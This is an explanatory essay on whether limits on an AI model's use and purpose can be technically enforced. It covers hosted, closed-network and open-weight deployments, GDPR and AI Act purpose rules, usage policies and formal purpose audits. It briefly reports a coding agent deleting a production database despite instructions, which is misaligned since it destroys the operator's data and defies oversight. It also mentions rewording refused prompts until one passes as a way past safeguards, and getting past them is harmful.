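# Can Limits on the Use and Purpose of AI Models Be Technically Enforced?

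## Where the use of a deployed model can be controlled

An AI language model is a general tool. The same model can summarise a patient's medical record or write an advertisement aimed at that patient, and nothing in its design restricts it to either task. Developers therefore publish usage policies, which are contractual lists of what customers may and may not do with a model, and customers add rules for their own staff. Laws on personal data commonly allow an organisation to use the data only for stated purposes. Lawyers call such a rule a purpose limitation, and the same kind of rule can cover a model.

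Most of these limits are written rules that work only while people follow them. Security engineers have worked for more than fifty years on building limits into computer systems, so that the system itself blocks the forbidden action. This works well for limits such as "only payroll staff may open this file". Whether it can also enforce limits on what an AI model is used for depends first on what parts a deployed model has and who holds them.

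### What runs when a model runs

A deployed model consists of weights and the software that serves them. The weights are the numerical parameters that training sets and that turn an input into an output. They are only a file until the serving software loads them onto a computer and answers requests. This software often has other functions too. *OllamaDrama* (2026), a study of attacks on self-hosted models, describes how the serving program Ollama also lists, downloads, copies and deletes models through the interface that takes prompts. Anyone who can reach all of those functions can replace the model as well as send it prompts.

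Operators also add instructions, filters, tools and logs. Instructions (the "system prompt") are text that the operator puts before each user's request. Filters are separate programs, often small AI models, that check inputs or outputs. Tools connect the model to other systems, so that it can query a database or send an email. A model that works through tools with little supervision is an agent. Logs record requests, responses and tool calls.

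A deployed system's behavior depends on both the model and the setup that runs it. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) compared a hosted coding assistant with one that a company ran on its own machines, and found a roughly 3.6-fold gap on a measure of defect repair. The comparison cannot attribute that gap to the model, because the serving software, the compression of the weights and the program steering the agent also differed. A restriction on use that works in one setup may likewise fail once someone runs the same weights in another.

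### Who sees the requests and who can change the system

A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests over the internet, usually through an application programming interface (API), a set of rules by which one program calls another. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the developer can then monitor use, limit the rate of requests, spot anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The customer controls its own application and the tools connected to it, but may not learn of changes on the developer's side. *Silent Updates* (2026), which measured what providers disclose after release, could not observe hidden system prompts or the internal routing of requests, and no outside overseer can observe them either.

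How much the developer sees depends on its contracts and the design of its service, and this became a subject of dispute in 2026. By default, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, keeps logs that may contain API customers' prompts and responses for up to 30 days, and exempts only customers it has approved. In June, its competitor Anthropic made 30 days of retention compulsory for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks show up only across many requests, as when an attacker rewords a refused prompt hundreds of times until one version gets through. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that financial institutions, law firms and healthcare providers could not use the models on those terms.

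Both companies then looked for a way to monitor use without holding the data. In August, OpenAI began testing a system that sends it a narrow safety signal without exposing the underlying prompts or responses, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic announced its own version in September. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that activity records can be stored in the customer's cloud account under the customer's encryption keys, while Anthropic's software scans them and sends any alerts to the customer's staff. In November the 30-day rule was still the default, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, with a temporary exemption for eligible customers. A hospital that wants to know whether the developer can see its patients' data therefore has to ask where the text is stored,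 whose software scans it and who may read it, because different parties may be responsible for each.

A customer can also run the model inside its own closed network, on machines it controls and with little or no internet connection. The weights may be public, or a developer may supply private ones under contract, as developers have done for military networks. The customer sees every request, while the developer sees only what the customer reports back. The customer also sets the instructions, filters, tools and logs. The developer can change the model only by supplying a new version, which the customer may choose not to install. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) says that monitored API access gives a business updates and provider-side controls, whereas open weights allow local data, customisation and control over versions but leave the business responsible for maintenance.

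Some deployments fall in between. For instance, when customers use Anthropic's models through Amazon's Bedrock service, the retained data stays in Amazon's cloud.

Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* stresses that such a release is irreversible. A hosting site can take its copy down, but copies that people have already downloaded remain, and nobody has to install the developer's later fixes. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) identifies which controls from a companion framework stop working after the weights are released. Identity checks on users, restrictions on inputs and outputs, and oversight of where and how people deploy the model all fail because they require the developer to control the interface between user and model. Developers can still release a model in stages,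 as happened with GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners evaluated it first, wider access and an API followed, and the full weights came last. Once the weights are out, the developer has little control beyond what it trained into them, and users can undo much of that with further training.

Whoever runs a copy of a model controls how it is used. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own servers has more control over its deployment than any customer of a hosted service has over theirs, while the model's developer has almost no control over the hospital's copy.

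| Arrangement | Who can see requests | Who can change instructions, filters and tools | Who can change the weights | Who can stop the use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Served by the developer | The developer's systems; contract and design decide whether its staff can | The developer on its side, the customer in its own application | The developer | The developer or the customer |
| Closed customer network | The customer | The customer | The developer by supplying new versions; the customer too, if it holds the weights in usable form | The customer |
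| Open weights | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy; nobody for all copies |

### Limits on deployment and limits on purpose

A deployment restriction states who may run a model, where, or with which tools. A purpose limitation states what the use may be for. The two often appear side by side in one contract, and they can aim at the same harm:

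| Deployment restriction | Purpose limitation |
|---|---|
| No use outside this network | No use for marketing |
| Only doctors may open the drafting application | Use only to treat the patient concerned |
| The model may not send email | No bulk advertising |

A machine can check each rule in the left-hand column against the network address of a request, the role attached to a login, or the list of connected tools. It has no comparable data to settle whether a paragraph about knee surgery is marketing.

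Organisations therefore use deployment restrictions to approximate purpose limitations, but these restrictions block some permitted uses and allow some prohibited ones. Cutting off the model's access to email hinders a mailing to former patients, but it also stops a letter to a patient's family doctor. Limiting use of the model to the hospital's network still allows a marketing employee at a desk inside the hospital to use it.

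### Deciding and enforcing

In access control, the branch of security that governs who may do what to which data, a policy is a rule precise enough for a machine to apply. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026), a survey of how AI applications enforce rules, uses the word in this sense. It leaves out laws such as the EU's data protection regulation, because someone must break a law down into smaller requirements before a machine can enforce any of it.

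Two components then handle each request. NIST's *Guide to ABAC Definition and Considerations*, from the US standards institute, calls them the policy decision point, which checks the request against the policy, and the policy enforcement point, which carries out the decision. For example, when a doctor's application asks for a patient record, the enforcement point in front of the record store holds the request and sends its details to the decision point. The decision point returns "grant" or "deny", and the enforcement point releases the record or reports an error. Because the two are separate, the hospital can change its policy without changing the application. In an AI system, enforcement points can be placed before the model, after it, at the data store, or at the tool boundary, where a proposed action passes from the model to a real system.

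An enforcement point that people can walk around is worth little. Security engineers reserve the term reference monitor for a mechanism that meets three requirements, which a current US security control, reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*, still sets out:

- It is always invoked. If some program can reach the data by another route, that program has to be as trustworthy as the monitor.
- It is tamperproof.
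- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody has grounds for saying that it works.

A large language model fails the last requirement because nobody can test the behaviour of billions of parameters on every possible input. A model instructed to police itself is therefore not a reference monitor, even if it behaves well. The monitor has to be a smaller program outside the model, and it can check only what reaches it.

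Control over a model's use also depends on where its weights are held. In *Towards Usage Control Models* (2002), Park and Sandhu distinguished a monitor on the server that provides a digital object from one on the client machine that receives it. A bank does not need to control the copy of a statement that a customer saves, because the bank's own records stay safe on its server. But Park and Sandhu argued that content needing central control must never reach the client's storage in readable form unless the client machine runs its own monitor. Hosted weights stay on the server, while downloaded weights are like the saved statement, except that the developer may care a great deal about what happens to the copy.

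### Four grades of enforcement

"Technically enforced" can describe very different situations. They fall on a scale:

- Prevented: the system cannot complete the forbidden action. A model with no route to a mail server sends no email.
- Detected while happening: a component recognises a breach in progress and can interrupt it. Whatever it fails to recognise goes through.
- Found afterwards: someone, or some program, discovers the breach in the logs. The harm may be done, and enforcement consists of consequences.
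- Only promised: a contract or an instruction forbids the act, and nothing checks.

One product can combine all four. Anthropic gives its Mythos 5.2 model only to approved partners, so other customers' requests for it fail. Classifiers check traffic in real time. Retained data lets automated systems find patterns across weeks of requests. The usage policy also covers conduct that these mechanisms don't detect, for which Anthropic relies only on the customer's promise to comply.

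Baracaldo makes a related distinction between hard enforcement, which is deterministic, and soft enforcement, which relies on a machine-learning model and carries no guarantee. She mainly criticizes rules written into prompts, which she calls "Pretty Please" enforcement. In her leading example, a coding agent deleted a production database despite clear instructions not to make any changes. Such a rule counts as a promise because the model usually follows it, but no other component stops the model when it doesn't.

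A control's grade also depends on whom it restricts. A check may prevent a clerk from opening a file, but an administrator who can switch the check off is held back only by a promise not to.

### A hospital that drafts discharge letters

In a hypothetical hospital, each patient has an electronic record containing their name, address, diagnoses, medicines, test results and doctors' notes. Ward doctors treat the patients assigned to them, while emergency doctors may need any record without warning. An administrator runs the computer systems, and a marketing office promotes the hospital's paid services, such as private physiotherapy. The patients also have a stake in the data, although they neither request nor hold it. Park and Sandhu call a person whom the data identifies an "identifiee subject".

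On the day a patient goes home, the ward doctor presses a button. The application fetches the patient's record, adds the hospital's instructions and sends both to a language model, which returns a draft letter about the stay. The doctor corrects and signs the letter, and the hospital sends it to the patient's family doctor. The model has four tools, which let it read one patient's record, search across patients by diagnosis or date, save a draft, and send a letter or email. Each run leaves working copies behind: the extract from the record, the prompt, the unsigned drafts and the log entries. The signed letter joins the permanent record and does not count as a working copy.

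The hospital sets three rules:

1. Staff and model may use patient records only for treatment.
2. Nobody may use patient records, or text that a model derived from them, for marketing.
3. The hospital and its suppliers must delete every working copy after 30 days.

The treatment rule overlaps with the marketing rule but does not make it redundant. Billing and medical research are neither treatment nor marketing, so only the treatment rule excludes them. A reminder about a flu vaccination that the hospital sells could count as treatment or marketing. The treatment rule also needs an emergency exception, which security engineers call "breaking the glass". Baracaldo's example is an emergency room doctor who is not the patient's primary physician but must still open the chart, because the patient could die if the doctor is refused access.

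How far the hospital can enforce its own rules depends on the deployment arrangement. With a hosted model, the deletion rule must also cover data on the developer's systems. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes a zero-retention arrangement for API customers, under which Anthropic stores no customer data after the response except as needed to comply with the law or combat misuse. Even then, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers. Under its ordinary commercial terms, it keeps prompts and outputs for up to two years if its classifiers flag them as violations, and the classification scores for up to seven. The hospital can delete its own copies on day 30, but it relies on a contract to have the developer's copies deleted.

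In a closed network, every working copy of the model, including backups, sits on the hospital's machines, and the hospital can delete them all. However, the hospital's own administrator could quietly disable the deletion. If the model's weights are open, a marketing employee can also download the same model onto a laptop, outside the hospital's filters and logs. That copy has no information about the patients until someone gives it their records, and the hospital controls the record store under all three arrangements.

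## What purpose limitation demands

The best-known purpose limitation is in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers personal data (information about an identifiable person). Under Article 5(1)(b), an organisation may collect such data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes", and must not process them further in ways incompatible with those purposes.

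"Specified" means the organisation has decided on a purpose by the time it collects the data, and has described it precisely enough for others to judge what it covers. In a 2013 opinion, the EU's data protection authorities said that purposes such as "improving users' experience" and "future research" are usually too vague. "Explicit" means the organisation has stated the purpose openly, so that patients and regulators can know what it is. "Legitimate" means the purpose itself is lawful.

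Organisations often find a second use for data they already hold. Under Article 6(4), they may go ahead if the people concerned consent or if a suitable law provides for the new use. Otherwise they have to test whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one, taking into account at least five factors:

1. any link between the two purposes;
2. the context in which the organisation collected the data, especially its relationship with the people concerned;
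3. the nature of the data, especially whether they belong to a specially protected category such as health data;
4. the possible consequences for those people;
5. safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes and keeping the key separately).

The regulation does not assign weights to the factors or set a threshold for passing the test, and the organisation that wants the data applies the test itself. In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier call the criteria "somewhat insubstantial and arbitrary" for this reason. They add that when several organisations reprocess data in turn, its use can move far from the original purpose.

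Besides passing the test, a use of health data must fall under one of the exceptions in Article 9, which include providing care and managing health services.

### Two hard cases for the hospital

The hospital's own rule allows patient records to be used only for treatment. It is stricter than the GDPR, which also allows use for compatible purposes. The hospital would have to amend the rule before either of the following uses, even if the law allowed them.

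Suppose a quality team wants to read 300 signed discharge letters and count how many list the wrong medicines. This purpose is closely linked to the original one, because the team is checking the care for which the hospital recorded the data. Patients come to the hospital for care, and most would expect it to check its own work. The nature of the data counts against the audit, because the letters are full of diagnoses. The consequences for patients are mostly good, because finding an error can lead to a corrected letter. But the letters also name the doctors, who could be badly affected if the audit ends in disciplinary action. As safeguards, the hospital can replace names with codes and let the team read the letters but not copy them. The audit is probably compatible with the original purpose.

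That answer changes if the company that sells the drafting application counts the errors to improve its product. The patients have no relationship with this company, and the purpose is now product development. Yet the activity looks the same, because in both cases somebody opens letters and counts errors.

In the second case, the hospital wants to fine-tune the model (train it further) on pairs of drafts and the letters that doctors signed. This purpose is less closely linked to the original one, because the hospital recorded the data to treat the patient in front of it, whereas training helps future patients. Someone who tells a ward doctor about an old addiction does not expect the story to become training material. The data are as sensitive as before, and the consequences are harder to contain because models can memorise passages from their training data. A detail about one patient might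 surface in another's letter, and deleting the source file would not remove it from the weights. Pseudonymisation also protects less in free text, where a rare disease and the name of a village may be enough to identify someone. The hospital's 30-day deletion rule for working copies is a further obstacle, because it covers the unsigned drafts.

Under the same five factors, a model that stays inside the hospital and only drafts discharge letters might still pass, but training a supplier's general product on the letters would be very hard to justify.

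Either project might be presented as research. Article 5(1)(b) treats further use for scientific research or statistics as not incompatible with the original purpose if safeguards are in place. But the GDPR's articles do not define research, and according to *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026), neither do the operative provisions of any other current EU law. A hospital that publishes a controlled study of medication errors in drafted letters has a good claim to the exemption, but a supplier that routinely feeds letters into its next release does not.

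### The pending changes to the GDPR

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* summarises its data protection part, which would change Article 5(1)(b). The proposal is not yet law, so the original wording still applies. On 21 October 2026, the member states agreed on their position, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. The European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026).

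Two of the proposed changes bear on the training case. Under one, described in a 2026 Council of the EU note, scientific research would count as a compatible purpose without any additional test. The note also proposes a definition of research based on principles such as independence, contribution to the public interest and verifiable results. If it became law, this definition would settle many of the compatibility questions that the five factors settle now.

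The other is a new article on AI. According to KIberblick, it would confirm that organisations may rely on "legitimate interest" to process personal data for developing and operating AI. This legal basis requires no consent, but the organisation must weigh its interest against those of the people concerned. Compatibility with the original purpose remains a separate requirement.

The Council's text is narrower for health data, which may be in a training set only as a residue that nobody collected on purpose. A developer that finds such data must delete them or, where that is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. This would not help the hospital, because its letters consist entirely of health data.

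The United Kingdom, which kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, has already changed its law. RPC's *ICO publishes updated purpose limitation guidance* (2026) describes compatible purposes that a 2025 act added to it. Applying a list of approved purposes requires less judgment than weighing five open factors, although someone still has to decide whether a given use fits a purpose on the list.

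### The AI Act's "intended purpose"

The EU's AI Act uses a similar term, "intended purpose", to mean something different. Article 3(12) defines it as the use for which the provider intends an AI system, including the context and conditions of use, as stated in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The provider is usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market.

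The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but appears to have left this definition unchanged. The changes to Article 3 begin at point 14 in the amending text, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

Under the GDPR, a purpose is attached to personal data and restricts what an organisation may do with them, whereas under the AI Act it is attached to a product and mainly determines which safety duties apply. Few duties apply to a system intended for drafting letters, but ranking emergency patients by urgency is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. If a hospital started to rank patients this way with its letter-drafting system, it would change the system's intended purpose and, under Article 25 of the Act as adopted in 2024, take on the duties of a provider.

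The same act can fit the purpose set under one law but not the purpose set under the other. A doctor who asks the drafting application to calculate a drug dose is using the patient's data for treatment, which the GDPR purpose allows, but is using the product for something its provider never intended. A marketing employee who follows the product's instructions to draft a note advertising private physiotherapy from a patient's record is using the product as intended, but is breaking the limit on the data.

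General-purpose models fit poorly with both laws. The GDPR requires an organisation to have a specific purpose by the time it collects data, but the developer of a general-purpose model does not know what its customers will do with it. "To train a model that can do many tasks" describes a method and gives little information about the use. Cripps' *Foreword and summary*, part of a law firm's response to a British consultation, argues that the conventional approach cannot work for generative AI, because the models respond to unpredictable inputs on an unprecedented scale.

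The AI Act partly addresses this problem by regulating AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025). The developer of a general-purpose model therefore does not have to pick one use. A company sets the purpose later, when it builds the model into a product such as a letter-drafting application. The Act will not take full effect until 2028.

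### A purpose attached to the trained model

Both laws leave a gap. Mühlhoff, a philosopher, and Ruschemeier, a legal scholar, propose closing it by attaching the purpose limitation to the trained model. They circulated the proposal in 2024 and published it in 2025.

In their example, psychiatric patients at a university hospital volunteer recordings of their speech and their medical records so that researchers can train a model to recognise depression or anxiety disorders from a voice. The researchers anonymise the data and train the model so that its weights contain no personal data either. The patients agree to this in order to improve diagnosis and treatment.

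The hospital then sells the model to an insurance company, which runs it on recordings from its telephone hotline. The GDPR does not restrict the sale because it does not apply to anonymous data. It applies once the insurer analyses a particular applicant's voice, but an applicant who refuses consent may get no insurance. The insurer could also build the model into a larger risk calculation that never displays or stores a diagnosis. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier describe a similar danger in hiring, where a company that evaluates job interviews could use the same model against people with depression.

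The sale harms the insurer's applicants, not the original patients. The applicants never gave the hospital any data, so a right to control one's own data doesn't protect them from the sale. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier therefore see possessing such a model as a form of power over anyone whose voice can be recorded, and want regulation to begin before anyone uses the model.

They propose two rules. The first is that people may train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which the training data were collected. The second is meant to stop the insurer from instead training its own model on anonymised recordings shared by the hospital. Anyone who trains on a dataset would have to prove why it was originally collected, and keep both the training and the model's use within that purpose.

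Whoever trains or reuses a model would first assess how others might use it, including in unintended ways. If high-risk uses are possible, the developer would enter the model in a public register. An authority would then decide whether the developer may release the weights openly. It could require hosted access instead, so that the developer can refuse customers whose application does not fit the registered purpose. This is the closest the proposal comes to technical enforcement. Only the law would bind people who download open weights to the stated purpose.

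Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier wrote before the AI Act was final. The final Act lists both recruitment and risk assessment for life and health insurance as high-risk uses, so the two buyers in the example would have safety duties once those provisions apply. Their main criticism still applies, because the Act does not require the buyer's use to match the purpose for which the patients gave their recordings.

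One objection to the proposal is that it would block good uses along with bad ones. A crisis helpline might want to use the same voice model to identify callers who need urgent help, and a neurologist might want to adapt it to detect Parkinson's disease, though the data was not collected for either use. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier reply that patients will volunteer more data if they can trust that it will stay with its purpose. That may well be true, but it would not let the neurologist adapt the existing model. Whether such uses are blocked depends largely on how broadly the first developer words the purpose. Their example of a stated purpose, "medical care", would allow both uses, and perhaps also an insurer's "prevention programme". They also alternate between requiring the same purpose and requiring a compatible one, and the second version brings back the flexible test that they criticise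 in the GDPR.

Stating the purpose in advance is also difficult. Funta and Kohlenz point out in *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR* that companies rarely collect sales data, such as transaction histories, for the explicit purpose of training models. The problem is harder for a language model trained on text from millions of websites, because its sources had many different purposes or none on record. A strict reading of the second rule would prohibit training it. The proposal suits a diagnostic model with one well-documented dataset much better than it suits the general model that drafts the hospital's letters. For the general model, it makes more sense to set a purpose as a condition on each deployment.

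### Usage policies as private purpose limits

Developers of general-purpose models already set conditions of this kind by contract. The fullest survey dates from April 2024. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the policies of 30 developers, 12 of which released the weights of their main models. He read each policy line by line, listed 127 distinct prohibited uses, and recorded which policies mentioned each one.

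Disinformation and harassment each appeared in 26 of the 30 policies. Privacy violations, discrimination and harm to children each appeared in 21. Far fewer policies restricted political content (nine), medical advice (eight) or weapons (seven). Anthropic listed 69 prohibited uses in its policy, while Writer, a smaller company, listed 14.

These counts measure how detailed a policy is, and a longer list is not necessarily stricter. Klyman counted a restriction only where a policy used nearly the same words, so one broad ban on "illegal or harmful" uses could cover a dozen items on the list but count as only a few. The counts also don't measure enforcement. Klyman found that developers alone decide what is acceptable, rarely disclose how they enforce their policies, and find them hard to enforce. The AI Act required developers of general-purpose models to disclose these policies but not to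 enforce them. China's 2023 rules did require providers to act against illegal use by warning users, limiting functions or suspending the service.

More recent policies attach conditions to some uses instead of banning them. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 prohibits tailored medical or legal advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". It also prohibits automated high-stakes decisions without human review in areas such as employment, insurance and medicine. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 requires a qualified professional to review advice in fields such as healthcare and law before it reaches consumers.

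The discharge letters seem to fit such conditions, because a doctor corrects and signs each one. But the developer's servers receive only the request for a draft. If a doctor signs forty letters without reading them, the developer sees the same forty requests as it would from a doctor who read every letter.

The clauses below, taken from these policies and from the hospital's rules, run roughly from the easiest to the hardest for a machine to apply:

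| Clause | What a machine would have to know |
|---|---|
| No use by competitors | Who the customer is and who owns it |
| No pornography | What the output contains |
| No hate speech | What the output contains, and whether the user wants new abuse or is asking the model to classify existing abuse |
| No spam | How many people will receive the text, and whether they agreed to |
| No medical advice without a professional | Whether a qualified person reviews the text before a patient relies on it |
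| No plagiarism | Whether the user will later present the text as their own work |
| No disinformation | Whether a claim is false, and whether the user means to deceive |
| Patient records only for treatment | What the person asking for the record will do with it |

A developer can apply the competitor clause when a customer signs up, if the customer is honest about its owners. It can use a classifier to detect pornography and hate speech, though the classifier will make some mistakes. Even here, the text alone may not show whether a use is allowed, because Klyman notes that policies against generating toxic content generally still let users ask a model to label it.

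The remaining clauses depend on facts that never reach the developer, though some reach its customer, the hospital. The hospital's mail system records how many people receive a letter, and its records system shows whether a doctor opened a draft before signing it, and for how long. The hospital can therefore check parts of the developer's policy that the developer cannot. Neither has a record of what a staff member intends to do with a patient's file.

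## Can a machine tell what an action is for?

To enforce a ban on using patient records for marketing, a hospital needs a way to tell which uses count as marketing. Computer scientists have proposed three ways to define an action's purpose: by a label someone attached to it, by the approved procedure it belongs to, or by the plan that led someone to choose it.

### Labels and workflows

Under the label account, someone labels both patient charts and the role of ward doctor as being for treatment, and the system grants access when the two labels match. *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2012) reviewed such systems and found that they all take the labels as given, and that none offers a method for working out which purpose a role or a piece of software serves. A role's label also covers everything its holder does, so a ward doctor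 who opens a neighbour's chart out of curiosity has the same label as the doctor treating the neighbour.

One early design, the Hippocratic database, requires a purpose to be stated with every request and compares each request with earlier ones that stated the same purpose. This comparison might flag a doctor who suddenly requests 400 charts "for treatment", but it would probably miss one who opens a single neighbour's chart.

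The workflow account attaches the purpose to a sequence of steps. For the hospital's discharge letters, the approved sequence might be that a doctor takes on the patient, opens the record, requests a draft, signs it and sends it to the family doctor. Opening the record a year later would fall outside the sequence, so this account reflects circumstances that a label omits. But somebody still has to decide which sequences to approve, and the workflow proposals that Tschantz and colleagues examined leave this to the auditor's intuition. The approved sequences may leave out an unusual step that a patient needs, and a doctor can follow every approved step for a forbidden reason.

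### Purpose as part of a plan

Tschantz and colleagues define an action as being for a purpose if and only if the person chose it as part of a plan to achieve that purpose as fully as possible. This holds even if the plan fails. For example, a doctor who orders a test to diagnose a patient is acting for the purpose of treatment even if the test finds nothing.

To make this precise, they use a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of choosing actions step by step when the results are uncertain. It has five parts:

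- S, the states that the world can be in, such as "X-ray taken, fracture visible";
- A, the available actions;
- t, which gives the probability of each next state after an action;
- r, the reward, a number for how well an action in a given state serves the purpose;
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

A strategy σ names one action for every state. Its value from state s is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of what follows:

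V(σ, s) = r(s, σ(s)) + γ · Σ t(s, σ(s))(s′) · V(σ, s′)

The sum runs over all possible next states s′. A strategy is optimal if no other strategy has a higher value from any state. The reward is the only part of the model that represents the purpose. The model describes a doctor planning for treatment if the reward is for correct diagnoses, and the same doctor planning for profit if the reward is for fees.

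Optimal strategies can still contain pointless actions. Once the patient has a diagnosis and no further reward is available, forwarding the record ten more times doesn't lower the total reward in the model. Tschantz and colleagues therefore add an action called Stop, which earns zero reward, and discard any optimal strategy that takes the same actions as another optimal strategy but keeps acting after the other has stopped. Only the remaining strategies count as plans for the purpose.

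### Auditing a referral

The main example is a hospital doctor who also owns a private practice that analyses X-rays. The hospital lets doctors send records out only for treatment. The doctor X-rays a patient and sends the record to his own practice, and an auditor wants to know why.

In the model, the X-ray is clear enough for an immediate diagnosis 90% of the time. Otherwise the doctor needs the practice's analysis, which leads to a diagnosis 80% of the time. A diagnosis is worth 12 and every other action is worth 0.

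With a discount factor of 0.95, diagnosing at once from a clear X-ray is worth 12. Sending the record first delays the diagnosis by a step and is worth 0.95 × 12 = 11.4, so no optimal treatment plan sends the record when the X-ray is clear. If the X-ray is unclear, sending the record is worth 0.95 × 0.8 × 12 = 9.12 and stopping is worth 0, so every optimal treatment plan sends it.

The audit program takes the model and a log of states and actions. It checks that the log is possible in the model, then calculates the best achievable value from each state. If a logged action was worth less than the best one available, or was worth nothing and was not Stop, no optimal treatment plan could have produced the log. A log that contains a referral after a clear X-ray therefore shows a violation.

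When the X-ray is unclear, the audit is inconclusive because the referral fits a treatment plan but also earns the practice money. Tschantz and colleagues model profit as a reward of 9 for each referral. On those numbers, the doctor's entire strategy would not be optimal for profit, contrary to what they write, because a doctor planning only for profit would also refer patients with clear X-rays and would have no reason to make the diagnosis afterwards. The audit is still inconclusive, because a doctor who wants both the fee and the diagnosis would produce exactly this log. Their earlier version, *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011), acknowledges that most people pursue several purposes at once, and that this makes it harder to tell which purpose an action serves.

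The same audit result means different things for the hospital's treatment rule and its marketing rule:

| Rule | No optimal plan for the named purpose fits the log | Some optimal plan fits the log |
|---|---|---|
| Only for treatment | Violation | Inconclusive |
| Not for marketing | Rule obeyed | Inconclusive |

The audit can therefore prove only violations of the treatment rule and only compliance with the marketing rule. Tschantz and colleagues suggest that auditors concentrate on logs that fit a forbidden purpose and no allowed one, since anyone whose log fits an allowed purpose can point to a legitimate explanation.

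The audit requires somebody to build a model of everything the doctor could have done, with probabilities and rewards. Computing time also rises quickly as the model gets larger. In a test on a small laptop, one audit took between 1.3 and 27 seconds with 1,088 states, and between about 4 and 70 minutes with 16,250.

That test concerned doctors who read the records of people they might treat one day. If a person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the next patient, reading their record counts as being for treatment only if it improves their care about 9,700 times as much as general study would. A hospital could turn this into a simple rule that doctors read a record only if the patient is much more likely than average to need care. In this way, the plan account helps people write the workflows that other systems take as given.

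Tschantz and colleagues concede that people do not plan like an optimising program. A tired doctor who orders a needless second opinion would fail the audit even without a bad motive. A "violation" is therefore a reason to question the doctor, which may show that the audit's model was wrong.

### What people mean by "for"

The survey in the 2012 paper tested whether the plan account matches ordinary usage. Respondents read a rule that hospital staff may share a patient's record with an outside specialist only to treat that patient, and then four stories about a case worker who shared a record. In each, the case worker's only goal was either to treat the patient or to cut the hospital's costs, and the specialist's treatment either succeeded or failed.

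Tschantz and colleagues recruited people online for 50 cents each and received 207 completed questionnaires. They excluded 20 respondents who got more than one factual question about the stories wrong. The other 187 answered as follows when asked whether the case worker had obeyed the rule:

| Case worker's goal | Treatment | Obeyed | Did not obey | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the patient | Succeeded | 182 (97%) | 3 (2%) | 2 (1%) |
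| Treat the patient | Failed | 177 (95%) | 8 (4%) | 2 (1%) |
| Cut costs | Succeeded | 45 (24%) | 133 (71%) | 9 (5%) |
| Cut costs | Failed | 31 (17%) | 147 (79%) | 9 (5%) |

The case worker's goal affected people's judgments far more than the result did. Most people excused the case worker in the second row and condemned the one in the third, the opposite of what we would expect if "for treatment" meant "led to successful treatment". The result made some difference, since 45 people excused the cost-cutter when the patient recovered and only 31 did when the patient did not.

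The stories stated the case worker's plan, which may have led respondents to think in terms of plans, as Tschantz and colleagues point out. The survey is good evidence of what a purpose rule means to people, but respondents knew the motive, and an auditor has to apply the rule without being told it.

### Using information for a purpose

The 2012 audit covers visible actions, such as sending a record. But people can also open a record for a good reason and then use one line of it for a bad one. *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use* (2013), by the same three researchers, extends their account to this case. Their test is to ask what someone would have done if they could not have learned the forbidden detail.

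Their example is an advertising network that has promised not to use visitors' gender for marketing. It can show one of three advertisements. The first is worth 9 if the visitor is a woman and 3 if the visitor is a man, the second is worth 7 for everyone, and the third is worth 3 for a woman and 9 for a man. Looking up the visitor's gender takes one step, which multiplies the advertisement's value by a discount factor of 0.9. Without the promise, the best plan is to look up the gender and show the matching advertisement, which is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 when the database has an entry. A network that ignores gender should show everyone the second advertisement, because half its visitors are women and the first and third are each worth only 6 on average.

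The auditor needs a richer model, a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the planner does not know the true state and updates its beliefs from observations. The auditor simulates ignorance of the forbidden detail by merging any two observations that differ only in that detail, and then solves for the best plan. If the network's behaviour does not fit any such plan, the network used the detail, pursued another purpose, had a different model of its situation or planned badly.

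This gives two possible definitions of compliance. On the stricter "cognitive" definition, the network must have chosen its actions by planning in ignorance. On the weaker "behaviourist" one, its actions only have to match what such a plan would produce. An auditor who has only the log can check at most the weaker definition, which behaviour that depends on gender can still satisfy. Suppose the second advertisement comes in two equally good versions, and the network shows one to women and the other to men. Each choice is optimal for a planner that ignores gender, so each passes the audit, yet anyone who sees which version appeared learns the visitor's gender. Comparing how the network treats many women and many men would expose the pattern.

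The hospital's auditor could apply the same test to a leaflet about private physiotherapy by asking whether the marketing office would have sent it to the same addresses without having seen any diagnoses.

*Purpose IR* (2026) applies a related idea to what an AI agent stores for later tasks. The agent may have to read a whole record to write one letter, but this does not entitle it to keep everything it read. A compiler tracks how stored results depend on what the agent read and allows the agent to keep only what the user's purpose authorises.

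### What a monitor can enforce

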